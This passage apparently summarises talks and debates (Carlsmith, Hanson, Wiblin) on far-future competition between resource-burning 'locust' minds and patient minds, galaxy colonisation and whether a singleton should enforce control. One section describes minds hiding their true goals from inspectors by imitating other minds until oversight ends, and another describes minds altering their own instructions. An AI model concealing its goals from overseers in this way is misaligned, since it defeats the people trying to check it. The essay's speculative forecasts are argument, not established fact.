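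### Patience and postponed care

Hanson usually argues that competition defeats restraint, but in *Long Views Are Competitive* he also gave a reason to think that it rewards patience. He predicted that our descendants will look much further ahead than we do and plan for competition more directly. He wrote that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the next year but is less likely to last for decades. He complained that people who say they care about the distant future mostly discuss what they want and assume that somebody will bring competition under control.

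Minds that burn everything for a little extra speed, or "locusts", might do poorly in the long run. Suppose locusts claim 60 percent of the galaxies within reach and use up nine-tenths of each, while patient minds claim the other 40 percent and keep them intact. Once every galaxy is claimed, the locusts have 6 percent of the original resources and the patient minds have 40 percent, which is 87 percent of what remains. If defence takes few resources, the patient minds can wait for the locusts to run out. But by then any planet in the locusts' territory would be gone, and patient minds need not be kind, since an expander could also save its galaxies for a later war.

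Caring minds could also expand as fast as the locusts and wait to put what they gained to better use until nobody could reach any more unclaimed galaxies. Their probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these would take up little room beside the engines, fuel and factories. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Even that lag would eventually matter in an endless race, but this race has to end because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

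The plan depends on the instructions surviving for billions of years. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Millidge, 2026) lists this among the requirements for sending probes to other galaxies but sets it aside as one of the harder problems. Computers can guard against accidental errors by comparing copies of the instructions. If each of five copies has a 1 percent chance of error, a majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 times. But this doesn't stop minds from changing their instructions on purpose, and after billions of years of expanding, they might have come to like it.

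Postponement also suits some values better than others. Someone who wants the universe to contain many happy lives may lose little by starting late, but those who want to preserve the Earth would have to spare it from the beginning, before it was used as fuel, and imitate their rivals everywhere else. They could probably still compete if leaving the planet alone were enough, but an early attack would force them to divert resources to defense just when growth mattered most.

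A commenter on the talk thought that Carlsmith gave the locusts too much weight. The commenter put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80 percent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. This assumes that all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and none if defenders do. But locusts could still take unclaimed stars even if defenders have the advantage. If they got 30 percent of the total value that way, the average loss would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 44 percent.

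Someone who mainly wants flourishing galaxies might accept losing a fifth of the billions that exist, but for the Earth the same odds mean a one in five chance of losing everything, and probably more, since it is such an easy target. The commenter did want serious precautions while defence dominance remained uncertain.

### Preventing expanders

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require "a good deal" of control over competition, at least when it involves locusts, minds that want only growth. Somebody would have to forbid their creation or stop them before they became powerful. That could mean limits on space colonization, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and weapons, enforced by a singleton or something close to one.

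Enforcement would have to come early, because defence dominance protects whoever arrives first, including locusts once they hold distant stars. Wiblin expects that a land grab lasting a few million years will decide who owns most of the universe from then on.

The enforcers would also need to recognise a locust. If caring minds can imitate locusts until the race is over, patient locusts can use the same strategy until the inspectors leave. The inspectors would therefore have to find out what each mind really wanted, because watching its behaviour would not be enough. Carlsmith finds such power frightening, and compared it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

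He isn't certain that anyone could use this power successfully. The authority would have to foresee unfamiliar threats, deal with internal conflicts and keep its values from drifting without stopping all learning. Selection can also act on many things at once, including minds, ideas and institutions, and it isn't clear what stopping all of it would mean.

People who ask for more control usually imagine it being used wisely, but Carlsmith warned that they might get something much worse. Even a government that was not totalitarian might become incompetent and stagnant, and might make every culture alike. He sees a trade-off between the dangers of too much control and those of too little. When a listener remarked that his answer sounded like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, he more or less agreed and said that the true answer is sometimes boring.

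How much of this risk is worth taking depends partly on what a world of locusts would be like. Carlsmith thinks people underrate it when they imagine mindless goo. Locusts that had to build spaceships and outwit each other would be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious and as varied as the species in an ecosystem. He still thinks such a world could be terrible, and the locusts' intelligence, consciousness or variety wouldn't help the Earth, because they would need just as much fuel.

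A questioner asked Carlsmith about alien rivals, a problem Hanson had also raised with Bradbury. Carlsmith accepted that a restrained civilization might lose to them, but he guessed that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

Another member of the audience suggested a narrower rule that would forbid locusts and leave everybody else free. Carlsmith agreed that this would help, if no other kind of mind turned out to have a dangerous advantage. People who care mainly about the Earth could ask for an even narrower law, forbidding only taking the planet apart. Inspectors could enforce it by watching one place instead of every mind. But locusts could still grow outside the protected zone, so the law would last only as long as its defenders could hold off whatever the locusts built there.
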